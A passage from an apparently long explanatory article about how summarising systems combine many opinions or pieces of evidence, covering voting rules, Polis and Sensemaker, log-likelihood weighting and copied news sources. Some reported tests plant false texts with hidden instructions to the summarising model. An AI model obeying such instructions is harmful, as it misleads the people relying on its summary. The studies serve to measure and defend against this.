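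Shah and colleagues compared the system with four others on summaries about one food and one health issue:

| Measure | Nutribullets Hybrid | Best score among the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Summary reflects the right label | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Food–condition pairs that also appear in the studies | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Relevance, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 3.03 | 2.66 |
| Fluency, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 3.46 | 3.76 |

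The system was much better at reflecting agreement or conflict, though its text was slightly less fluent. When the researchers added conflicting results to a set of studies that had previously agreed, its updated summaries reflected the change 76% of the time, compared with at most 50% for the other systems.

But the 0.89 mainly shows that the writer followed its label. A program scored the summaries by searching for phrases such as "evidence is mixed" and "more research is needed", and the writer had worked from an example with the same label. The labels were less reliable. When the researchers checked 179 cases by hand, they found that the system had chosen the right label for 78% overall, but for only 56% of the contradictions. They attributed the errors on contradictions to the extraction stage. The model that classified relations was right 69% of the time.

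Their own example also shows how extraction can lead the rule to a wrong result. The system reports conflicting findings about pears and two cancers. The passages printed from the four studies discuss fruit and flavonoids (compounds found in many plants), but four of the five database rows list "pears". A rule that compares rows can't detect that the extraction models replaced fruit and flavonoids with pears.

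Shah and colleagues point out that people can guide the system by defining new aggregation rules. Adding a "mostly agree" label and the number of studies on each side would fix the problem with the nineteen-to-one split, although the writer would also need example summaries with that label.

### Choosing a few statements for many people

A consultation may produce hundreds of distinct opinions, too many to report one by one. One solution is to publish a few statements that represent the participants.

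Suppose a council asks 100 residents about a new road and will publish five statements. Sixty residents want the road, and all approve the same five statements about its benefits. Twenty oppose it because of wildlife, ten because of the cost and ten because of the noise. Each group of opponents approves only one statement, about its own concern.

Choosing the five most approved statements would give all five places to the supporters. Proportional representation instead gives groups places according to their size. With *n* people and *k* statements, a group of *n*/*k* people who agree deserves one statement. Here that is 100/5 = 20 people, so the supporters deserve three statements and the residents worried about wildlife deserve one.

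The method of equal shares is one way to do this. *Proportionality Press*, a website that compares selection rules, describes it on the page *Together, we'll build the BG of 2050*. Everyone receives the same amount of virtual money to spend on statements they approve, and the rule selects a statement if the people who approve it can pay for it together. If each resident has one coin and each statement costs twenty, the sixty supporters can buy three statements and the wildlife group can buy one. The two groups of ten can't afford any. If the most approved remaining statement fills the last place, that place also goes to the supporters.

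Another rule, called Chamberlin–Courant, includes as many people as possible, counting anyone who approves at least one selected statement:

| Rule | Statements selected | Residents who approve at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Five for the road | 60 |
| Method of equal shares | Four for the road, one on wildlife | 80 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Two for the road, one each on wildlife, cost and noise | 100 |

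The last selection includes everybody but misrepresents the balance of opinion, because three of its five statements oppose a road that 60% of residents want.

Maly, Nardi and Rey (2026), in *Proportionality Press*, found a similar but weaker pattern in real votes. In one dataset, activists had discussed which political messages to prioritise. The five most approved comments included 66% of voters, equal shares included 71% and Chamberlin–Courant included 79%. Equal shares replaced one policy message with a call to impeach Donald Trump, which had about 10% fewer approvals but represented people who cared less about the policy messages. The Chamberlin–Courant selection contained comments that were much less popular and seemed more random.

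### Generative social choice

In the road example, equal shares leaves out the twenty residents who worry about cost or noise. Together they are numerous enough to deserve a statement, but no existing statement satisfies both groups. A new one, such as "The road would cost too much and bring too much noise," might.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write statements like this. Their method repeats three steps until there are *k* statements:

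1. Find the statement that would best satisfy some group of *n*/*k* people, judged by the group's least satisfied member.
2. Add it to the selection.
3. Set those people aside and continue with the rest.

The model has to write statements for groups and predict how each person would rate any statement. Fish and colleagues prove that if it did both perfectly, the selected statements would satisfy balanced justified representation. This means that the *n* people can be divided equally among the *k* statements so that no group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statement below it.

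The guarantee is modest. If twenty of the 100 residents would all rate a missing statement "excellent", the condition requires only that at least one of them be assigned a statement they rate that highly, so the other nineteen could still be dissatisfied.

GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings on a seven-point scale were wrong by 0.93 points on average. Fish and colleagues first tried to produce each statement with a single prompt, but the model struggled to find groups of people who might agree. It was good at writing a statement once it had a group, so they used a clustering program to group people with similar views. This supports separating aggregation from writing, but it is an observation from building the system, not a controlled comparison.

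They tested the method by asking 100 people in the United States about abortion policy and producing five statements. Another 100 people rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from the same responses in one prompt. The researchers assigned each statement to twenty raters in the way that gave the highest average rating:

| Result | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
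|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group that would jointly do better with a statement from the other set | 5 | 9 |

The new method did slightly better than the single prompt on every measure. A group would have needed twenty members to break the condition, and neither set left out a group nearly that large. Abortion is heavily discussed in the United States, so GPT-4o may have learned the main positions in training. The new method's advantage could be larger on an unfamiliar local question.

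Because each statement represents an equal number of people, readers can roughly gauge the balance of opinion by counting them. Three of the five statements clearly supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest checking the selected statements with real votes instead of the model's predictions. Participants could vote on the selected statements and on one another's own statements, and the organisers would adopt the selection only if no participant's statement revealed that the selection had neglected a large enough group.

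*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the method to statements of different lengths. In one example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone, but they would suggest an even split. Under the extended rule, the majority's statements receive nine-tenths of the space.

Stating a count, such as "nine of the ten critics", shows how many people hold a view more clearly and briefly than giving each view a proportional share of the words. With proportional length, a 100-word summary of the ten critics' opinions on the performances would contain ninety words of praise and ten of criticism. This is unreliable because readers have to know the convention, and ten words may not be enough to explain a complicated objection.

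Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on the comments of 41 people in a public consultation, with a limit of about 160 words per summary. They could not ask the original reviewers how satisfied they were, so they used GPT-4o to predict each person's satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 6. PROSE's average scores ranged from 3.39 to 3.87, compared with 2.75 to 3.10 for a single prompt. A simpler method that clustered similar texts and gave each cluster a proportional number of words also beat the single prompt on three of the four sets. These scores are predictions, and the people themselves might have rated the summaries differently.

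### Looking for one statement that everyone can accept

PROSE and its predecessor can return statements that contradict one another. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, instead looks for a single consensus statement. Fish and colleagues explain that its fine-tuned language model writes several candidates, and the Schulze voting rule then combines rankings of them. Participants preferred the resulting statements to ones written by human mediators.

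Schulze's rule compares the candidates in pairs. If one candidate beats each of the others, it wins. Suppose that 100 residents rank three drafts about the road:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Build the road | Build a smaller road | Build nothing |
| 40 | Build nothing | Build a smaller road | Build the road |
| 15 | Build a smaller road | Build the road | Build nothing |

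The smaller road beats the full road by 55 to 45 and building nothing by 60 to 40, so it wins. Choosing it may be a good decision for the council, but it would be misleading as a summary of opinion, because 85 of the 100 residents would prefer something else.

The order of the steps also limits what the rule can do. In the Habermas Machine, a model writes drafts first and the rule then chooses among them. If no draft mentions the noise, the rule can't add it. A rule that combines opinion records before the writing starts can include any concern found during extraction.

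A model asked to find agreement may invent it. In *Self-Agreement* (Ding and Ito, 2023), GPT-3 wrote possible agreements between different opinions, and a second model chose the one most similar to all of them. In one example, three opinions each named a different country (India, China or the United States) as the one with the top development indicators. GPT-3 wrote that "we agree" that all three countries have top indicators, which none of the opinions had said. A smaller model trained by Ding and Ito began the same way but added that the three opinions differed on the answer.

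### Using votes: Polis and Sensemaker

Some consultations can measure agreement without extracting it from text. In Polis, an online tool for public discussion, participants submit short comments and vote to agree or disagree with other participants' comments. The software uses the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, whose members tend to agree with one another.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis looks for comments that are popular in every group. For each group, it takes the number of people who agree, *A*, and the total number of votes, *V*, and estimates the chance that a member agrees. It then multiplies the estimates:

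consensus = (*A*₁ + 1)/(*V*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*V*₂ + 2) × …,

with one fraction for each group.

Adding 1 and 2 makes the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted. Here are two invented comments:

| | Group 1 (98 votes) | Group 2 (18 votes) | Share of all voters who agree | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 80 agree, estimate 0.81 | 14 agree, estimate 0.75 | 81% | 0.61 |
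| Comment B | 98 agree, estimate 0.99 | 3 agree, estimate 0.20 | 87% | 0.20 |

Comment B has more support overall, but comment A scores three times as high because both groups like it. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score this way so that a large group can't outvote a small one. A small group united against a comment can therefore keep it from scoring well.

The result depends on how the software draws the groups. If it put all 116 voters in one group, comment B would score 0.86 and comment A 0.81, reversing their order. Polis also leaves people out of the grouping if they have cast too few votes. The cut-off is often seven votes, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number".

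Sensemaker, a set of tools from Google's incubator Jigsaw, can turn Polis data into a written report. Warren County, Kentucky, used both in a month-long consultation about Bowling Green's future that, according to Google Cloud, produced about four thousand ideas. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* explains that a program selects the statements for the "common ground" and "differences of opinion" sections from the votes alone. A language model then summarises them, with citations that let readers check the original statements and vote counts.

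According to the documentation, the program excludes statements with fewer than 20 votes, so that two votes in favour can't pass for broad support. *SensemakerにYouTubeの高評価だけ入れたらどうなる?*, nishio's Japanese notes on the program's code, gives the other cut-offs. Common ground requires at least 70% agreement. For a difference of opinion, the shares who agree and disagree must both be between 40% and 60%. Like Polis, the code adjusts the shares by adding 1 to the count and 2 to the total.

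These cut-offs leave a gap. Suppose 100 critics vote on whether a film's plot works, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. The adjusted shares are 59.8% and 40.2%, so the plot counts as a difference of opinion. If one critic switches from no to yes, the shares become 60.8% and 39.2%. The plot then counts as neither common ground nor a difference of opinion, so it appears in neither section.

Sensemaker and Polis can also produce different results from the same votes. The code in nishio's notes calculates agreement across all voters, so comment B would qualify as common ground with 86% agreement, even though most of the smaller group rejects it.

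The report doesn't use the votes throughout, either. According to Jigsaw's documentation, the model identifies themes from the text of the statements and ignores the votes. The overview at the top draws on those themes and doesn't refer to the sections on common ground and differences. Its percentages are shares of statements, not of people, so a topic can look important because a few residents wrote about it often. Someone who reads only the overview gets generation-time aggregation, even though later sections use vote counts.

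The rules also need suitable data. According to nishio, if someone used YouTube likes as votes in favour, with no figures for dislikes, almost every comment with at least 20 likes would be classed as common ground, and the program would find almost no differences of opinion.

A newer version of Jigsaw's tools uses "simulated juries", in which a model predicts whether participants would agree with a proposition. Jigsaw suggests using the top-ranked propositions in later polls, which would test the predictions. Without such a poll, the report would present a model's guesses as public agreement. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should support people's participation, not replace it, and that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions.

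### What each rule favours

All of these rules can start from the same opinions, yet they benefit different people:

| Rule | What it keeps | What it hides | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts for each aspect | The size of each side | Which opinions belong together | Groups that take part in large numbers |
| Nutribullets Hybrid's labels | Whether any studies conflict | The balance between them | A single dissenting study |
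| Sensemaker's cut-offs | Clear agreement and near-even splits | Majorities between about 60% and 70% | Large majorities |
| Polis's consensus score | What the groups have in common | What divides them | Small groups that vote together |
| Method of equal shares | Views of groups with at least *n*/*k* members | Smaller or scattered groups | United groups above that size |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Something for as many people as possible | The size of each group | Small groups with distinctive views |
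| One consensus statement | A position that many can accept | How many would prefer another | People near the middle |

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that rewarding comments for having support across political groups could make moderate comments more visible and leave people with other views unrepresented. That may be acceptable when the aim is to calm a bitter argument, but probably not when it is to find out what people think.

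Choosing a rule is therefore a value judgement. Separating aggregation from writing makes that judgement visible but can't settle which rule is right. A council that chooses after seeing the results can pick whichever rule favours its own plans, so it should set the rule and the cut-offs in advance.

A council can also run several rules to see how much the choice of rule matters. When Maly and colleagues selected five comments from each of 20 Polis datasets, the five most approved comments were the same as those chosen by the method of equal shares in ten datasets. In the other ten, the two selections differed, so a council would have to explain to some residents why a comment they supported was left out.

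## Aggregating evidence when the question has a right answer

A council that summarises opinions about a road has to choose a rule that suits its values. But a question of fact, such as whether a company lost a deal because of price, has a right answer, so one rule for combining the evidence can produce more false conclusions than another. Counting the sources on each side is the obvious method here too, but the count for one answer doesn't show how reliable those sources are, whether they copied one another or how many others gave a different answer.

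### Why two votes can mean different things

Suppose Wu's system for explaining why business deals succeed or fail reads three recorded conversations about a lost deal and six about another deal, and two conversations in each set point to price. A rule that requires two votes accepts price as the reason for both. But the evidence is much weaker for the second deal, because four of its conversations don't point to price, compared with only one for the first.

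Wu calculates how much weaker, using invented error rates. A reading correctly identifies a reason in 90% of cases where it applies and falsely identifies it in 20% of cases where it doesn't. Before any reading, the probability that the reason applies is 0.2, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

Each conversation that points to price multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, because such a reading is 4.5 times as likely when price really was a reason. Each conversation that doesn't point to price multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth. The two cases then come out as follows:

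- Two of three: 0.25 × 4.5² × (1/8) = 0.63, which is a probability of about 0.39.
- Two of six: 0.25 × 4.5² × (1/8)⁴ = 0.0012, which is a probability of about 0.001.

The general formula is easier to read in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Let *π* be the starting probability, *α* the true-positive rate and *β* the false-positive rate. If *k* of *n* sources assert the claim, then

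log odds = log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) + *kA* + (*n* − *k*)*D*,

where *A* = log(*α*/*β*) is the effect of an assertion and *D* = log((1 − *α*)/(1 − *β*)) is the effect of a silence. *D* is negative whenever *α* is larger than *β*. For a fixed number of sources, more votes always mean higher odds. Requiring at least *t* votes is therefore the same as requiring log odds of at least

*T*(*n*) = log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) + *t*(*A* − *D*) + *nD*.

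A fixed number of votes is thus a probability threshold, but the last term lowers that threshold with every extra source. Wu calls this count-scale drift. With the rates above, it looks like this:

| Sources read | Probability with exactly two votes | Votes needed for a probability above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 25 | practically 0 | 15 |

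The number of votes needed grows by about 0.58 for each extra source, so requiring roughly six sources in ten would be much closer to a constant standard than always requiring two. More accurate readings make the two-source rule drift further, because at 95% and 5% each silent source divides the odds by 19 instead of 8.

This reasoning assumes that silence is informative, as it is in Wu's system, where the model could have named price each time. When a search system retrieves six passages from thousands, a passage it never retrieved had no chance to support the claim, and a retrieved one may cover another subject. If silence is uninformative, *D* is zero and the probability is 0.84 in both of Wu's cases. Two votes among six can therefore give a probability of 0.84 or 0.001, depending on how one interprets the other four sources.

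Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues (2015), in *Fusing Data with Correlations*, had already used the same formula to decide which facts from the web to believe. They count a source's silence against a fact only if the source provides other information in the same area. For example, a source that covers only Barack Obama should not be penalised for omitting George Bush's profession.

### Weighting sources by reliability

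Wu proposes adding up the readings' log-likelihood ratios instead of counting votes. Each reading's ratio is *A* or *D*, calculated from the error rates of similar readings. These rates are calibrated, meaning they were measured on cases with known answers. The total converts to a probability, so the same cut-off works for three sources or 25.

This also settles how much weight each source deserves. Wu gives three illustrative levels of reliability:

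| True-positive and false-positive rates | Effect on the odds if the source asserts the claim | Effect if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 35% | × 1.6 | × 0.69 |
| 75% and 25% | × 3 | × 0.33 |
| 95% and 5% | × 19 | × 0.05 |

An alternative to these is a rule that uses hand-set weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0 and accepts a claim when its total reaches 1.0, as Wu's working system does. Four assertions from the least reliable group add up to 1.2, so the rule accepts the claim. Three from the middle group add up to 0.9, so it doesn't. But the four assertions from the least reliable group multiply the odds by about 6, while the three from the middle group multiply them by 27. Starting from a probability of 0.2, with no silent sources, the rule accepts a claim with a probability of 0.60 and rejects one with a probability of 0.87.

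Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the rule ranks the two cases in the wrong order. Wu proves that weighted votes rank cases with the same sources correctly only if each weight is proportional to *A* − *D*. For the three levels here, the weights must be in the ratio 1 to 2.7 to 7.2. Even with these weights, the threshold changes with the number of sources.

Some systems add a bonus when several sources agree. If all the sources have equal weight, changing the threshold can achieve the same effect. The bonus is also unnecessary when a system adds log-likelihood ratios, because the sum already includes each independent assertion.

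Naming a different reason is evidence against price being the reason, but "insufficient evidence" is little evidence either way. Wu therefore recommends separate ratios for naming the reason in question, naming another reason and giving no answer. The working system ignores the last two.

Under another common rule, noisy-OR, each assertion can establish the claim by itself. If each has a 0.5 chance of doing so, one, two and three assertions give probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Noisy-OR gives less extreme results when there are many assertions, but contrary evidence cannot lower them.

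### Sources with a common origin

Multiplying the odds once per source assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, but news reports often don't. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample left out many of the matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, syndication or newspapers with the same owner.

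They then asked four models to judge false claims about invented people. Each model saw either one report of a claim or three identical reports from different outlets:

| Model | False claims accepted, one report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
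| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and a note telling them about the common origin made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note consistently. All of these are older models. They had no other knowledge of the invented people in the test and accepted true claims about them about as often as false ones, so the test measures how repetition affects a model without such knowledge.

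Repetition doesn't always matter this much. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies of a document and found that answer accuracy mostly stayed the same. It tested whether copies help a model answer correctly, whereas Metales and colleagues tested whether copies make a falsehood more persuasive.

A separate aggregation stage can allow for copying explicitly. Wu puts sources with a common origin in one block and multiplies the block's total evidence by

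*κ* = 1/(1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)),

where *m* is the number of sources in the block and *ρ* measures how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose three reports support a claim, each would multiply the odds by 4.5, and the starting probability is again 0.2:

| Correlation *ρ* | Reports count as | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 sources | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 sources | 0.70 |
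| Close to 1 (copies) | 1 source | 0.53 |

Wu describes the formula as a rule of thumb that is exact only at the two extremes, and has not tested it. Using it also requires knowing which sources belong together. The software that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second check, which looks for names that didn't appear in the earlier article, recognised most language-model rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

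Even so, imperfect detection helped. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the judge only one report from each detected chain of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% for plain copies and to 34% for rewrites with invented details. But phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. The method doesn't catch outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately, because their reports look independent.

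Correlation between sources is sometimes a reason to trust their agreement more. Pochampally and colleagues describe sources that tend to find the same truths but make different mistakes. When such sources agree, the claim is more likely to be true than a formula that assumes independence would give, so discounting their agreement would be wrong.

In an example from Pochampally and colleagues, four of five programs that extracted facts from Obama's Wikipedia page produced the false statement that he was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the judge who swore him in. Treating the programs as independent gives the statement a probability of 0.62. Three of the four use similar extraction rules, and taking the correlations into account lowers the probability to 0.37. This method needs figures for how often each combination of sources is right or wrong together. The number of combinations doubles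 with every added source, so Pochampally and colleagues use approximations for larger sets.

### When to give no answer

A probability lets designers decide in advance when the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer. Asserting a claim with probability *p* then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), compared with 1 for giving no answer. The system should therefore assert the claim only when *p* is above 0.9 and, by the same reasoning, reject it only when *p* is below 0.1. In Wu's example, the system would give no answer if two of three votes supported the claim, and would reject the claim if two of six did.

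Wu proposes two such cut-offs. The working system has only one, a total weight of 1.0, so it can't distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that the evidence barely addresses.

A probability alone is ambiguous in the same way as a merged value of 0.5. If each supporting source multiplies a claim's odds by three and each opposing source divides them by three, five sources on each side leave the probability where it started, as if there were no sources. The aggregate therefore also needs to include the evidence on each side.

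*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a format that would do this. For each claim, the system returns a set of passages that support it, a set that refute it, and a decision to support, refute or abstain.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Wu's formula gives the true probability only under several conditions, and ordinary problems can break each of them:

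| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| A silent source had the chance to support the claim | The search missed the source, or the source covers another subject |
| Sources make their errors independently | Copying, shared data, or a model that sees its earlier readings |
| The error rates are right | A small labelled sample, a new model or a changed prompt |
| A source's reliability group doesn't depend on the answer | The model finds a good reason more often when the claim is true |
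| The starting probability is right | The mix of cases has changed |

Wu's design violates the second assumption because each reading includes context from earlier conversations. It probably also violates the fourth, and Wu expects that violation to make the calculated evidence for a claim somewhat too weak.

The third assumption is hardest to meet for rare claims. If the true-positive rate is 90%, one assertion multiplies the odds by 90 when the false-positive rate is 1%, and by 900 when it is 0.1%. A few hundred labelled cases are too few to distinguish those rates reliably.

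The fifth can fail even with plenty of data. In a separate study that predicted the outcomes of deals, Wu used earlier cases to adjust the predictions, which made them slightly worse for later cases. Wu attributes this to a change in how common each outcome was.

### Wu's experiment

The experiment tested how the model reads the sources, not how a rule combines them. Wu began with 1,000 deals whose outcomes had either a known reason or no determinable reason, but only 162 were usable. Wu used 129 of these to find out how common each reason was and the other 33 for the test.

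Precision is the share of the system's reasons that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct reasons that it found. Instance F1 combines the two for each deal and then averages across deals.

| How the model read the conversations | Precision | Recall | Instance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Separately, with no context | 0.806 | 0.418 | 0.520 |
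| Separately, with context from earlier ones | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| The same, with a prior as a fallback | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

The prior is the most common reason among deals with a similar number of conversations. Adding it raised the split system's instance F1 to match the single prompt's, but the single prompt did not include the prior.

Separate reading was more precise but found fewer of the correct reasons. A system that names a reason only when it is confident will usually be more precise, and Wu didn't test a single-prompt version told to be equally cautious. With 33 deals, a difference of 0.05 in instance F1 amounts to about two deals, so the experiment can't establish which approach is better.

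All the versions that read conversations separately combined the results with the hand-set weights that Wu criticises. No experiment compares those weights with the proposed log-likelihood ratios. The comparison would take little computation, because Wu has stored the records and could combine them under each rule without running the model again. If the theory matters in practice, the weighted vote should become less precise as the number of conversations grows, after allowing for how common each reason is.

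### Estimating reliability from agreement

Wu's method needs cases with known answers, which a search engine rarely has for a new question. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, instead estimate reliability from the way sources agree. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, has four steps:

1. A model drafts a summary without the source under assessment and splits the draft into separate claims.
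2. The model decides whether each source supports, contradicts or takes no stance on each claim.
3. A program scores the source by comparing its stances with those of the other sources.
4. The system removes sources with low scores, and a model writes a new summary from the rest.

Leaving the source out of the first step stops its author from influencing the claims used to judge it. To save computation, the tested version splits the sources into two random groups and judges each group on claims from the other.

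The score rewards agreement only when it is informative. For each pair of sources, it is the rate at which they take the same stance on the same claim, minus the rate at which their stances match on different claims. Suppose half the claims are true and two sources each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on the same claim 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and match on different claims 50% of the time, so their score is 0.18. Two sources that contradict every claim match 100% of the time on both measures, so their score is zero.

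More generally, if both sources take a stance on every claim, the expected score is

2*π*(1 − *π*) × *η*₁ × *η*₂,

where *π* is the share of claims that are true. Each *η* is how much more likely that source is to support a true claim than a false one. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims and other sources that are informative on average, honest reporting gives a source its best chance of inclusion.

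They tested the method on about 2,400 questions from two datasets, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, a model wrote four faithful paraphrases of a reference text, one short but correct answer, one deceptive text, and one false text with hidden instructions to the summarising model. The table gives the share of summaries that answered correctly:

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
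|---|---|---|
| Summarise all the sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Ask the model to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Keep only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These gains are large, but the test favoured the method. The four faithful sources paraphrased the same text, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Jiang and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates before scoring, and doing so here could have merged the faithful majority into one source. Some of the gain probably also came from removing the text with hidden instructions, which a dedicated filter might have caught.

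A smaller test used real web pages for 43 questions, with hidden instructions added to one page per question. Truthful Text Summarization answered 65.9% correctly, compared with 46.3% for summarising everything. On average, the deceptive sources scored 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of truthful ones at 0.049. Jiang and colleagues also found that about 23% of the dataset's labels were doubtful.

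Another test added four sources that contradicted every claim. A simple majority score ranked these four highest, and only 9.5% of the resulting summaries were correct. Truthful Text Summarization scored them near zero, and 74.2% of its summaries were correct. But the truthful sources' scores also fell, from around 0.1 in the main ClashEval test to about 0.03. The average truthful source passed only because Jiang and colleagues had lowered the threshold for this test from 0.06 to 0.01.

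Sources that coordinate on a specific false story are more dangerous than sources that reject everything. Suppose two of seven sources are always right, and the other five support every false claim and contradict every true one. If half the claims are true, the formula gives each of the five an average score of +0.17 and each accurate source −0.33, so the method would remove the accurate sources. Its guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the other sources are informative on average.

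Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If ten sources agree and one contradicts them, agreement alone gives no reason to believe the dissenting source. They suggest giving more weight to reputable sources, which again requires outside knowledge.

The method also separates only part of the aggregation from the writing. A stated rule selects the sources, but how the remaining ones are combined still depends on the model that writes the final summary. Removing outliers can make sense for facts, but the same rule could exclude film critics for disagreeing with the majority.

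### Models that pick a side

A model may give a one-sided answer even when it has an explicit option to report a conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on 150 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC for which annotators had labelled the evidence as conflicting. The models received the evidence directly and could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient.

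One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the 150 claims. Four newer models did so more often, and the instructions made a large difference:

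| Model | One-sided verdicts, detailed instructions | Brief, neutral instructions | Detailed instructions, after listing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

The detailed instructions explained when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples. Xu turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, so the rates might be lower in normal use.

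The models had often detected the conflict. In a separate prompt, Xu asked only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both could quote evidence from each side. The question didn't work reliably enough with the other two models to support a conclusion.

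Listing the evidence for and against before giving a verdict is a small step towards separating the stages. It reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models, but GPT-5.6 Terra also began to report conflicts that weren't there. On Xu's sample, Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence and 11 more "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence.

The panel also gave a definite verdict on 17% of 35 claims with insufficient evidence, close to its rate for conflicting evidence. This partly supports Wu's view that models tend to give a conclusion whether or not the evidence justifies one, although the panel used the "conflicting" option for 77% of the claims with conflicting evidence.

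Majority voting can overrule a model that is right. Xu examined 27 of the panel's one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence and found that in 13 of them, two of the three models had outvoted a third that didn't take a side. Reporting a conflict whenever any model detected one cut the rate of one-sided verdicts from 18.7% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. Requiring high confidence helped little, because the panel's average confidence was almost as high for one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence (0.90) as for correct definite verdicts (0.93).

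All these rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged that three should keep the label "conflicting" and the other judged that two should, but they picked none of the same claims.

Xu also tried something close to a separate aggregation stage. A model split each claim into smaller ones and labelled the evidence for each, and a fixed rule turned those labels into a verdict. Accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 39%, because the rule treated minor qualifications the same as objections to the main claim. For a rule like this to work, the records would also need to include how much each point matters to the whole claim.

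## Writing the summary from the aggregate

Once a rule has combined the records, what remains is to put the aggregate into prose. Aghaebe and colleagues do this in two steps, each with its own prompt:

1. The model receives a film's seven merged values, such as "plot: 1" and "script: 0", and writes one short sentence about each aspect. The sentence should sound like something a critic would write.
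2. The model receives the seven sentences and joins them into a paragraph. It should keep a neutral tone, avoid listing the points and add no opinion that the sentences don't support.

Aghaebe and colleagues describe the merged values as positive, negative or mixed evaluations. But the first prompt defines only 1 (favourable) and 0 (unfavourable), so the model has no definition for 0.5, the value for a tie. A third definition and an example would fix this, but the size of each majority would still be missing because merging removes it.

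The second prompt also includes an instruction to give a fair account of differing perspectives, but by then each aspect has a single verdict, so the model can only contrast one aspect with another, as in "good acting, weak script". It could write that balanced-sounding summary about ten critics who all admired the acting and disliked the script, or about ten who disagreed on both.

### Reasons that no critic gave

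"The script is bad" doesn't sound much like a critic, so the first prompt leads the model to add a reason. In the prompt's example, "script: 0" becomes "The script lacks depth and coherence". The 0 means only that the verdict on the script was unfavourable. The critics might have objected to the dialogue, the jokes or the ending, but the records given to the model contain no reasons.

The summaries of *The Words* show the effect. Five models wrote about the film from the merged values, which were apparently unfavourable for the plot and the pacing. They found five different faults with the plot:

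| Writing model | The plot is | The pacing is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | thin | dragging |
| Llama 3.2 3B | underwhelming and shallow | uneven |
| Llama 3.1 8B | underdeveloped | uneven |
| Qwen3 4B | disjointed | sluggish |
| Qwen3 14B | incoherent | inconsistent |

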